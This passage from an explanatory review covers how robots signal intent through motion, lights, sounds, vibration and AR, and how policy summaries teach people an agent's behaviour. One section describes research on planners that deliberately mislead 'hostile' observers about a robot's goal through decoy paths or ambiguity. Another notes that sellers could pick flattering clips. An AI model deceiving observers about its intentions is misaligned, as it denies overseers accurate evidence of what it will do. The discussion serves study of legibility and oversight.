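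### When the observer model is wrong

The same weakness affects legible movement in general. *SLOT-V* (2022) reviews approaches in which researchers wrote the observer model by hand, and proposes learning it from data instead. This would help if people mostly share the same expectations, but the answers about HERB suggest that they may not.

The model can also be wrong about what people see. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, note that earlier planners assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. From the side of the lobby, a swing to the left might look like a change of speed. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for robots that deliver items to people, accounts for where each observer stands and which way they are facing. This is harder with a crowd, since a curve that is clear to one person may be out of sight or misleading for another.

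A legible path may show people where a robot arm is going, but how they respond also depends on what they have seen the robot do before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Left alone, the competent version would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the incompetent one in 25%. People made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot and withheld more necessary ones from the incompetent robot, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the movement was legible or predictable, people were also more sensitive to poor behaviour from the competent robot.

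Exaggerated movement also takes up space. The detour in the lobby example adds only 9% to the journey, but a narrow corridor may have no room for one, and a robot that swings left to signal its goal might get in someone's way. The detour also has no benefit if nobody is watching, so the delivery robot could reasonably go straight when the lobby is empty and curve when people are waiting near both doors.

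### The same mathematics can hide a goal

A planner that can make a robot's true goal seem likely can also make a false one seem likely. If the delivery robot is going to the right-hand door but starts by driving one metre directly left, the observer model gives that door a probability of only 0.23, and the trip becomes a third longer than the direct route. To keep its goal ambiguous instead, the robot could start by driving two metres up the middle of the lobby. The probability of each door would stay at 0.5, and the trip would be 5.61 metres, 12% longer than the direct route.

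Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, combine both aims in one planner. Each observer can see part of the area and has a rating from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The planner looks for a path with the highest total of:

rating × legibility, for each friendly observer, plus |rating| × (1 − legibility), for each hostile observer

The score for each observer covers only the part of the path that they can see. The robot can hide its goal from a hostile observer by heading for a decoy, making several goals look equally likely or staying out of sight. Heading for a decoy in full view may hide the goal better than staying out of sight. Showing the goal to a friendly observer conflicts with hiding it from a hostile one where both can see the same stretch of path.

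Yammanuru and colleagues mention military operations and games as uses for hiding a robot's goal. Hiding it can also protect privacy, for instance when a care robot is delivering medicine. But if a robot may be hiding its goal, its movement is weaker evidence of what it intends. Until the robot turns, a curve to the left that reflects its real goal can look identical to one meant to mislead, and the observer has no way to check. An engineer could tell which it was by comparing the path with the goal in the robot's log.

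### A goal is not a reason

Even an honest and perfectly legible path usually signals a robot's intent without explaining it. If the delivery robot turns early towards the long corridor, a passer-by learns where it is going but not why.

As the acted attempts show, movement can sometimes also convey the cause of a decision, if the cause is physical and the robot's body can act it out. The delivery robot might start towards the busy doorway, slow down, and then turn away. Someone watching could infer that it turned away because of the crowd. But this would take extra time and bring the robot closer to the people it was trying to avoid. No obvious movement conveys a low battery, a more urgent parcel, or a comparison, such as the long corridor scoring 6 points better than the short one.

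## What can lights, sounds, gaze, touch and projected images convey?

A robot that can't act out a low battery can still show it with a red lamp or a battery icon. Lights, sounds, gaze, vibrations and images can convey information that movement can't, and they don't lengthen the robot's path. Most of them rely on a code, though, and while strangers understand some codes at first sight, they have to learn others.

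| Channel | What it conveys best | Do people have to learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | State, direction, urgency | Usually, apart from conventions such as red for a fault |
| Gaze and gesture | Direction, and which object the robot means | Not much for pointing, more for "your turn" |
| Sounds | Urgency and mood | Often |
| Icons | Objects and needs | Rarely, if the object is familiar |
| Vibration | One of a few messages, to one person | Yes |
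| Projected and headset images | Paths, places and obstacles | Rarely for a path, often for symbols |

### Lights

*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes lights on CoBot, a robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a building. A light can stay on after a spoken sentence would have ended, and people can see it from farther away than they can read a screen. This matters because CoBot can't operate a lift and has to ask people for help.

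CoBot's software picks out the part of the robot's state that people need to know, such as an obstacle blocking its path, and matches it to one of a small set of adjustable light patterns. One strip of lights shows the state of the task and another shows navigation. According to *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), the signals made people more willing to help the robot. *The Power of Color* (2018) describes a related study in which participants thought that all the light animations made the robot a better partner, but only some of the animations helped them understand it faster and more accurately.

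People can also misread a familiar signal when a robot uses it. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) expected people to understand a turn signal on a robot as easily as on a car. But in a pilot study with 13 people, some thought the blinking light showed where the robot would go, while others took it as an instruction to go that way themselves.

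In the main experiment, 40 people each walked down a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide while a robot came towards them. The two could pass only by keeping to opposite sides. The robot started blinking when the person was 7 metres away and changed lanes at 2.75 metres, which gave the person about two seconds' notice at a normal walking pace. Half of the participants also saw the robot change lanes earlier, at the far end of the corridor, where it was not in anyone's way. The researchers call this a passive demonstration because the robot did nothing to attract attention.

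Each group had ten people. These are the shares who came into conflict with the robot, by blocking its path or swerving at the last moment:

| | No light | Light |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 100% | 90% |
| Demonstration | 70% | 20% |

The light alone made almost no difference, but it was very effective after people had seen it used once. Conflict rates would be lower in an ordinary corridor, because the researchers set out to cause conflicts by having the robot always move to the side that people tended to choose, as late as possible. Robots that gave a demonstration also took a curvier path, which may have made people more careful. But this can't explain the drop from 70% to 20%, since both of those groups saw the curvier path.

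The delivery robot could therefore use its turn signal at every corner, even when nobody seems to need it, so that people in the office learn what it means. Fernandez and colleagues leave open whether one demonstration would be enough to teach people a signal they had never seen on a car.

*Human-Robot Communication* points out that robots' lights use overlapping combinations of colour and pattern for different operating states, and suggests standardising them. Until then, someone who has learned what a light means on one robot may misread it on another.

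### Gaze and gesture

A robot can point to one object among several, which is hard to do with a lamp on its body. When a robot turns its head towards a corridor, people need little teaching to understand that it is about to go that way, because people usually look where they are going.

Other messages, such as an invitation to take a turn, are harder to convey. In *It's your turn!* (2021), participants in virtual reality took turns with an industrial robot arm to pick up objects and put them down. After its own turn, the arm used a gesture, a light or both to invite the person to continue, or gave no signal. Only 20% to 40% of participants immediately understood that it was their turn in the first round. The gesture or the light alone worked about as well as no signal, and only the combination worked noticeably better. Participants who didn't understand rearranged the objects, gestured to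 the robot to carry on or tried to move its arm. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence that these misunderstandings occur than of how much combining the signals helps.

Gaze can also mislead. People gather information with their eyes, so others can usually tell what they have noticed from where they look. A robot with a laser scanner may detect people all around it without turning its head. *Unclogging Our Arteries* describes a robot that displays a gaze in a hallway only to show which way it intends to go. This gaze can signal direction accurately, but a passer-by who thinks the robot has looked at them may wrongly assume that it has seen them.

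### Sounds and icons

Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on explainable robots and virtual agents and found none that studied non-word sounds. They suggested that explaining with "beeps and boops" might be much harder than explaining with speech.

Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, tested sounds on a robot cat designed to help older people who live alone. The cat's collar had coloured lights and a small screen for icons. To remind its owner to take medicine, for example, the cat meowed three times, showed a picture of pills and flashed a red light.

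The researchers recruited 315 people over 65 to take part online. One group received the complete signals, another received them without sound, and a third received them without icons. All three groups saw the lights. Participants read about nine situations and wrote down what they thought the cat was trying to communicate. The researchers counted an interpretation as correct if it was clearly defensible, even if it wasn't exactly what they had intended.

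| Message | Sound and icon | Icon only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take your medicine | 62% | 85% | 41% |
| Drink some water | 47% | 67% | 20% |
| I need charging | 79% | 70% | 49% |
| I like being petted | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Median of all nine | 62% | 70% | 41% |

Icons were essential when the cat started the exchange and had to refer to something, such as pills. Adding a meow often made these messages harder to understand, perhaps because it suggested that the cat wanted something for itself. A sound could be enough when the cat was responding to the person, because someone who is stroking a cat already has the context to interpret a purr.

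Participants then went through the situations again, choosing between possible meanings. Their judgements improved even though nobody told them the right answers, but the group without icons improved least. Sounds therefore seem better for attracting attention or expressing a mood than for giving a reason. The delivery robot could chime to make people look up, but it would need a picture to show that its battery was low.

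Designers can't rely on their own sense of what is obvious. In an earlier version, a blue light flashed with the medicine reminder, and all four members of a focus group associated the light with a medical emergency.

### Touch

A vibration can reach one person without disturbing anyone else, even when that person's eyes and ears are busy. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) used a wearable device with a single vibrating motor. One long vibration meant that the robot would go first, and three short pulses meant it would give way. The code was arbitrary, so the researchers taught it to participants beforehand.

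The harder problem was deciding when to signal, since constant buzzing would be annoying. Every half second, the robot's planner does the following:

1. It estimates how likely the person is to believe that the robot will give way, based on the robot's recent movement and its last signal.
2. It considers sending either signal or none. For each option, it plans the robot's movement and predicts what the person will do if they expect to go first and if they don't.
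3. It scores each option on the robot's progress, the person's effort and the risk of collision, and subtracts a fixed cost for sending a signal.
4. It carries out the first step of the best option and starts again.

The planner assumes that a signal loses its force over time, because the robot's intentions may change. If the person initially thinks both intentions are equally likely and has only the signal to go by, the probability that they believe the signalled one after *t* seconds is:

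P = (A e^(−t/M) + 1) / (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

A sets how strongly people believe a new signal, and M sets how slowly the effect fades. If A is 8 and M is 3 seconds, the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80 after 3 seconds and 0.58 after 9.

Suppose the delivery robot intends to give way to someone at a crossing. In this invented example, the penalty is 4 if the person realises this and 14 if they stop too. If they are only 50% sure that the robot will give way, the expected penalty is 9. A signal that makes them 90% sure reduces this to 5. Signalling adds a penalty of 2, for a total of 7, so the robot should signal. If the person is already 95% sure, the expected penalty without a signal is 4.5. Even a signal that removed all doubt would raise the total to 6, so the robot should not signal. In simulations, the planner likewise signalled only when it was unclear who should go first.

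Twelve people then crossed paths with a real robot. In one condition, it used both vibrations and movement that took the person's likely response into account. In another, it used only the movement, and in the third it simply avoided collisions.

| | Vibration and movement | Movement only | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to give way | 94% | 72% | 33% |
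| Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

(The paper's text gives 92% and 9% for the vibration condition.) The signal was especially useful when the robot meant to go first, which people couldn't reliably tell from its movement. But participants had learned the code, and in ten practice trials per condition, the researchers revealed the robot's intention after every crossing. The results show what a small, well-learned code can achieve, but they don't show how an office visitor would respond, since a visitor wouldn't have learned the code or be wearing the device.

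### Projected and headset images

A drone has no face or arms, so it can't gaze or point. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) explored using images instead. Participants wore a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that overlaid semi-transparent graphics on their view of the room to show what the drone would do next (VRROOM, *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*).

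The same kind of headset can show a robot arm's path before the arm moves. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), 32 people judged whether 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. The headset showed them a series of blue virtual arms along the planned path, among the real blocks. In a second condition, a monitor showed the path in a 3D model of the scene. In a third, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

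Participants were right 76% of the time with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no display. The difference between the monitor and no display was not statistically significant. Judgements took 12 seconds on average with the headset and 19.4 with the monitor, a reduction of 38%. The paper's summary gives the reduction as 62%, but that is how much longer judgements took with the monitor. The headset may have done better partly because participants could see the actual blocks, while the monitor showed the blocks only as a cloud of points from a depth camera. Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the movements, which is too many for a safety check.

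An image can also appear on the robot itself. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose covering a robot with a mirror-like display. If the robot is about to touch someone's left forearm with its right hand, the hand shows a live picture of that forearm. A small portrait shows whether the robot or the person should make the contact.

Twelve people tried this in virtual reality. They had to work out who should touch whom and where, in 72 trials each.

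| Signal | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture and gaze | 82% | 5.1 seconds |
| Mirror image before the robot moved | 97% | 2.3 seconds |
| Mirror image while the robot moved | 94% | 2.9 seconds |

People found it hard to tell from gestures and gaze which of two neighbouring body parts was meant, such as the forearm or the upper arm. The mirror image removed most of this ambiguity. However, participants were told what each signal meant and practised with it first, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand the mirror image without instruction. In a care home, the image could show a patient where a robot was about to touch them, but not why.

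### Combining signals outside the laboratory

Signals that work in a video may fail when people meet the robot. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested the same signals on 97 people online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot used either its own lights or a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which gestured, turned its head and spoke. The researchers then asked people what the robot had communicated.

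| Message | Lights | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turning | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The lights worked best for errors, which they signalled by flashing red, and worst for turns, which they signalled with a yellow light that swept along the robot like a car's indicator. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are as effective as the humanoid for simple states such as errors, but in their own results the humanoid did better for these too.

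The humanoid also announced "Turning left," so these results don't show what gestures convey alone. In another test, the robot was stuck behind an obstacle. When the humanoid looked and pointed at the obstacle, 28% of people thought the robot was signalling an error. When it also asked them aloud to clear the way, 54% thought so, compared with 77% for a flashing red light. But "error" was the nearest available answer to "blocked", and someone who heard a request for help could reasonably have answered that the robot wanted attention. The red light also looked much the same as the one for an internal fault, so it couldn't show people that they needed to move something.

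On average, people interpreted 65% of messages correctly online and 35% in the museum. Accuracy fell most for lights. The museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, from different angles and with more distractions. Studies based on videos, including the comparison of four channels by Cohen and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well signals work in a real corridor.

### Signals on self-driving cars

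Some self-driving cars on public roads use turquoise marker lamps to show other road users that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that Nevada had approved the lamps for its production cars and that California had approved them for test vehicles. Other vehicle lights don't use turquoise, so people are unlikely to mistake the lamps for brake lights or indicators, but only those who have learned what the lamps mean will understand them. The lamps show only that the car is driving itself, not whether it has detected a pedestrian.

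Other outward signals address pedestrians directly. Fernandez and colleagues mention a patent application for lights that would show which way a car will turn and when it is safe to cross in front of it. Signaling "I am stopping" is safer than signaling "you can cross", because a vehicle in the next lane may not stop. The difference has to be obvious to pedestrians, though. In the robot corridor, some people mistook a signal about the robot's path for an instruction about their own.

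Evidence from robots applies only loosely to cars. The yellow light that confused museum visitors might be clearer on a road, where people expect indicators. In *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021), people rated two flashing lights at 5.7 on average and a single one at 2.5. However, people can still end up on the wrong side of a corridor when a robot uses a light they prefer.

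Screens in Waymo's driverless taxis give passengers a more detailed view, showing the planned route and the road users the car has detected. If the car stops and the screen shows a pedestrian in front of it, the passenger can guess why. The guess may be wrong, because the screen also shows many things that didn't affect the decision. A better explanation would highlight only the pedestrian, after the software had checked that the car would have kept going if the pedestrian hadn't been there.

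### From an act to its cause

Most of these signals indicate an action or a state because they can convey only a few distinct messages, such as the two in the vibration code. A robot with five possible actions and ten possible reasons would need 50 signals to cover every combination, or 15 if it signalled the action and the reason separately. Chi and colleagues warn that having to keep track of many signals could discourage people from using a robot.

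A simple signal can convey a cause if the cause is one of the robot's few listed states. In slides on CoBot, Veloso (2017) lists questions that people might ask a robot, including "What are you going to do next?" and "Why are you late?", and shows a light that means "blocked". The light explains why the robot is standing still but doesn't show what is in the way or why the robot hasn't gone round it.

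An image can show more because it can place the action and its cause in the same scene. At the fork, the delivery robot could project a small map onto the floor, with a solid line down the long corridor and a faint line down the short one to a cluster of dots at the busy doorway. The passer-by would see the robot's route, the route they had expected it to take and the crowd they hadn't known about. If the dots then disappeared and the solid line switched to the short corridor, the map would also show that the crowd had caused the robot to choose the long one, provided the robot had actually rerun its planner without the crowd.

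The headset images of the robot arm come close to this, since a virtual arm passing through a real block shows what is wrong with a path. But Rosen and colleagues asked people whether the arm would hit something, not why the robot had chosen its path, so their results don't show how well people would understand a projected cause. Rosen and colleagues also note that projectors need controlled lighting and that objects can block the image. A floor map suits only causes that have a location, such as a crowded doorway. It's not obvious how the map would show that one parcel is more urgent than another.

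## Can people learn how an agent decides from examples of its behaviour?

A map on the floor can explain a single turn to a passer-by, but the office manager, who has to decide whether the delivery robot can run unattended at lunchtime, needs to know how it behaves in general. Watching recordings of the robot from the beginning is a slow way to learn this, because it spends most of its day in empty corridors and a viewer would probably give up before seeing anything useful.

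A policy summary spares the manager most of this, but the manager still has to work out the agent's general behaviour from a few situations or clips, so a lot depends on which ones the designer picks.

### Picking the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that picks situations in which a bad choice would cost the agent a lot. It measures the importance of a situation *s* from the agent's own Q-values:

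I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

A driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time, so the decision to turn has low importance. The decision to take a motorway exit has high importance because missing it can cause a long delay.

At the delivery robot's fork, the values are −41 and −47, so the importance is 6. Suppose the robot also passes the top of a staircase, where turning away has a value of −30 and driving on has a value of −530, so the importance is 500. A summary with room for only one clip would show the robot turning away from the stairs. That is probably the right clip for the manager, but it would not help the passer-by, who asked about the turn at the fork.

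The program builds the summary while the agent runs in a simulator:

1. At each step, calculate the importance of the current situation.
2. If the list of clips has room, add the situation. If the list is full, add it only if it is more important than the least important one there, and remove that one.
3. Save the steps just before and after the situation, because a single moment rarely makes sense alone.
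4. Skip the next stretch of the run so that the clips don't overlap.
5. Continue for a set number of runs, then show the clips on the list.

Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. The program keeps only a running list, so it doesn't have to store every game.

If the building has several staircases, they could fill the whole summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one on the list. For example, if the list has room for two situations and holds the staircase (importance 500) and the fork (6), the basic method would replace the fork when the robot reaches a second staircase with an importance of 480. The variant compares the new staircase with the old one, finds it less important and keeps the fork. This protects only situations that are already on the list. If the robot had reached both staircases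 first, the fork would have been added only if it was more important than one of them.

The importance measure also depends heavily on the worst available action. If the robot could drive into a wall at the fork, and that action had a value of −500, the fork's importance would rise from 6 to 459, even though people don't need an explanation of why the robot avoids walls. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions.

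### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir tested the method on Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent would play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some contained random clips, and some contained the first clips from an agent's run.

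The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. People had trouble telling the two weaker agents apart with any summary, and even random clips made it easy to tell the best agent from the worst. The first clips misled people about that pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game and viewers expected it to die.

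In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of correctly telling the two weaker agents apart were 4.2 times as high with the diverse summaries as with the basic method. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other two pairs of agents. People often justified their choice by pointing out that the diverse summary showed the weakest agent getting caught by a ghost.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

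These experiments show that clips can help people recognise skill, which is easier than learning how an agent decides. A viewer can see that one player eats more ghosts without knowing when it will chase them. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier user studies had focused mainly on how proficient an agent seemed and whether people should trust it. It also argues for choosing clips by more than the gap between Q-values. Even so, researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) tests written summaries against it.

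### Choosing examples for a particular kind of learner

A harder test is whether people can predict what an agent will do in a situation they haven't seen. To choose examples that help with this, a designer needs some idea of how people generalise from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two possibilities. People might infer the agent's rewards from its behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and then work out what it would do next to earn them. Or they might imitate, by finding the most similar example and copying its action.

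In either case, the designer looks for the set of *k* examples, T, that gives the highest value of:

similarity(policy that learner M reconstructs from T, agent's actual policy)

The two kinds of learner need different examples. Suppose the manager knows the costs and risks of each route but not the weight *w* that the robot gives to collisions, which is actually 1. The short corridor costs 22 + 25*w* and the long one 39 + 2*w*, so when the robot takes the long one, the manager can infer that *w* is more than 17/23, or about 0.74.

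At a second fork, a detour would avoid the same 23 units of risk but take 30 more in time and battery, and the robot goes straight on, so *w* must be less than 30/23, or about 1.30. At a third fork, the detour takes only 5 more and the robot chooses it, which shows only that *w* is more than 0.22. The manager already knew that, so a summary for someone who infers rewards should include the first two forks but not the third. For this kind of learner, Lage and colleagues similarly looked for the smallest set of examples that rules out every reward function that would lead to different behaviour.

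Someone who learns by imitation needs an example close to each kind of situation the robot meets, such as a crowded lift or a wet floor. The program chooses examples for this learner one at a time, each time adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining situations.

In simulations, computer learners usually did best with summaries made for their own way of learning. One task used a grid of tiles whose colours determined the agent's rewards. The researchers tested two programs with the summaries they later showed to people. A program that inferred the agent's rewards predicted all nine test moves from summaries made for that method, but only two from summaries made for imitation. A program that imitated the agent predicted seven from the summaries made for imitation and one from those made for inferring rewards.

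Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people either the coloured grid or a simulation of HIV treatment. In the treatment task, bar charts showed six biological measurements and the agent chose among four treatments, with the disease and drug names disguised. Each person studied one summary, predicted nine actions and described how they made their predictions.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
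| Described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring rewards | One person | 27% |
| Correct predictions with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| Correct predictions with the reward summary | 33% | 37% |
| Correct predictions expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |

People therefore used both approaches, depending on the setting. Lage and colleagues suggest that people tend to imitate when a subject is unfamiliar. Matching the summary to the learner improved predictions in the treatment task, although the summaries' formats may have contributed. The imitation summary showed separate cases, while the reward summary showed sequences of three, which may have covered less variety. In the grid task, people who described inferring rewards got 66% of predictions right, and those who described imitating got 27%. But this comparison involved only 31 people, and those who understood the task best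 may have been the most likely to describe it in terms of goals.

Even with the better summary, people got more than half of the treatment predictions wrong. Some people in the grid task thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour. Unlike a programmed learner, which considers only the features its designer gives it, people find patterns of their own.

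### Comparing agents and following teams

If the manager has to choose between two robots, separate summaries may not show how they differ. Suppose a second robot gives collisions less weight, so it takes the short corridor at the fork but, like the first, turns away from the stairs. A one-clip summary of each robot would show it turning away from the stairs, so the two summaries would look the same.

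*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) therefore proposed summarising the situations in which two agents disagree. For these two robots, such a summary would include the fork and omit the stairs. The paper gives the example of people choosing a self-driving car, some of whom would accept slightly less safety for a faster journey. Developers have a similar problem when changing the reward settings alters an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. But a summary of disagreements can't reveal a fault that both agents share. If neither robot can detect a crowd behind a glass door, they will behave alike there and the summary will omit the door.

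With a team of agents, viewers also need to know which agents work together and which tasks have to come first. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's run as a Hasse diagram, in which arrows show the order of tasks. The paper's program goes through each agent's tasks in turn, adds a node for each new task, labels it with the agents involved and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. It then removes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects.

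Suppose three delivery robots have to move a crate. Robot 1 fetches a trolley and then lifts the crate with robot 2. Robots 2 and 3 clear the loading bay before the lift and unpack the crate after it. The diagram has arrows from "trolley" and "bay" to "lift", and from "lift" to "unpack". It has no arrow between "trolley" and "bay" because either could come first. The program removes robot 3's direct arrow from "bay" to "unpack" because the path through "lift" already shows that order.

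In a simulated rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes each, while graphs adapted from a method for single agents had 534. The comparison is uneven because each diagram covered one run and the larger graphs covered 100. Each of the 100 runs also produced a different diagram, so one diagram shows clearly what happened in a single run but may not show much about how the team usually behaves.

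Twenty people answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the larger graphs. However, the new summaries gave the diagrams' information as a table of robots and tasks with a list of ordering rules. The study therefore supports the choice of information but doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams.

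### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for chess ideas that people might not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters through examples, without describing them in words.

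AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and in one of the layers the researchers studied, the list has 16,384 entries. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights for these numbers, called a direction, and that a higher weighted sum means the concept is more strongly present.

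To find such directions, the researchers took these steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, of slightly different strength, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones from its search.
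3. They looked for a direction that gave the preferred continuation a higher total at every step.

In symbols, the direction *v* has to satisfy this condition at each step *t*:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers for the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the list for a worse one. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, (4, 2, 1) for the preferred continuation and (1, 2, 3) for the worse one. A direction that counted only the first number would give totals of 4 and 1. The method favours directions like this, with few non-zero weights. When a plan works by preventing something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

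Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they found other positions that fitted it and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved more this way than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

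The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers built one set of basic directions from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's games, then checked which set reproduced each concept more accurately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set did better however many basic directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters. A concept that passed was unusual in human games, but some players might still have known it.

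The researchers focused on the network's late layers, where they expected more complex ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a compatible pattern in a different chess network. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

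Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

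In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have moved it further forward, provoked a pawn move from the opponent and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept this one illustrates, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly and say it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common.

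All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Altogether, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the results varied so much between the 13 concepts that they imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which is still less than half the gain.

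The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers compared the computer student's progress with training on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The players might have improved because the final puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, and argue that elite players already look for unusual moves, so a general hint is less likely to help them. That is plausible, but a second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested it. The study had only four players, and one of them accounted for almost half of the extra correct answers, so it shows that this kind of teaching may be possible but doesn't establish how well it works.

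The study also relied on exceptional learners. World champions have spent their lives extracting ideas from chess positions, and these four spent a long time on each puzzle. An office manager with five clips of a robot has less to learn from. Schut and colleagues say that people who aren't champions might need a different way of teaching.

### Hidden failures and false rules

A summary can omit an agent's worst faults because the agent's own Q-values determine what counts as important. At the glass door with the undetected crowd, the robot might assign −10 to driving on and −12 to waiting, so the situation has an importance of only 2 and stays out of the summary. If the robot could detect the crowd, it might assign −60 to driving on, and the importance would be 48. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may overlook situations that people would consider important, and suggest combining the importance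 values of several agents. This would help at the glass door only if at least one of those agents had better sensors.

Rare failures are easy to miss even when the robot estimates the stakes correctly. If it stops safely at the stairs 98% of the time, five randomly chosen clips of it reaching the stairs have a 90% chance of showing no failure. The manager would need 149 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if one of the five clips does show a failure, the manager might conclude that the robot falls 20% of the time. Amir and Amir recommend conveying how likely each situation is. The designer could do this with a short label on each clip, which should also give the robot's success rate in that situation.

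Someone selling a robot could also deliberately choose clips that make it look good. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to show off players, and note that these videos often include only successes. A buyer would do better to name situations in advance and ask to see what the robot does in them.

Clips that accurately show an agent's behaviour can still suggest a false rule. If every detour in the summary happens at a crowded doorway, viewers can't tell whether the doorway or the crowd caused the detours, just as they couldn't from a saliency map that highlights the doorway. More clips of crowded doorways wouldn't help, but one clip of an empty doorway and one of a crowd in the open lobby probably would.

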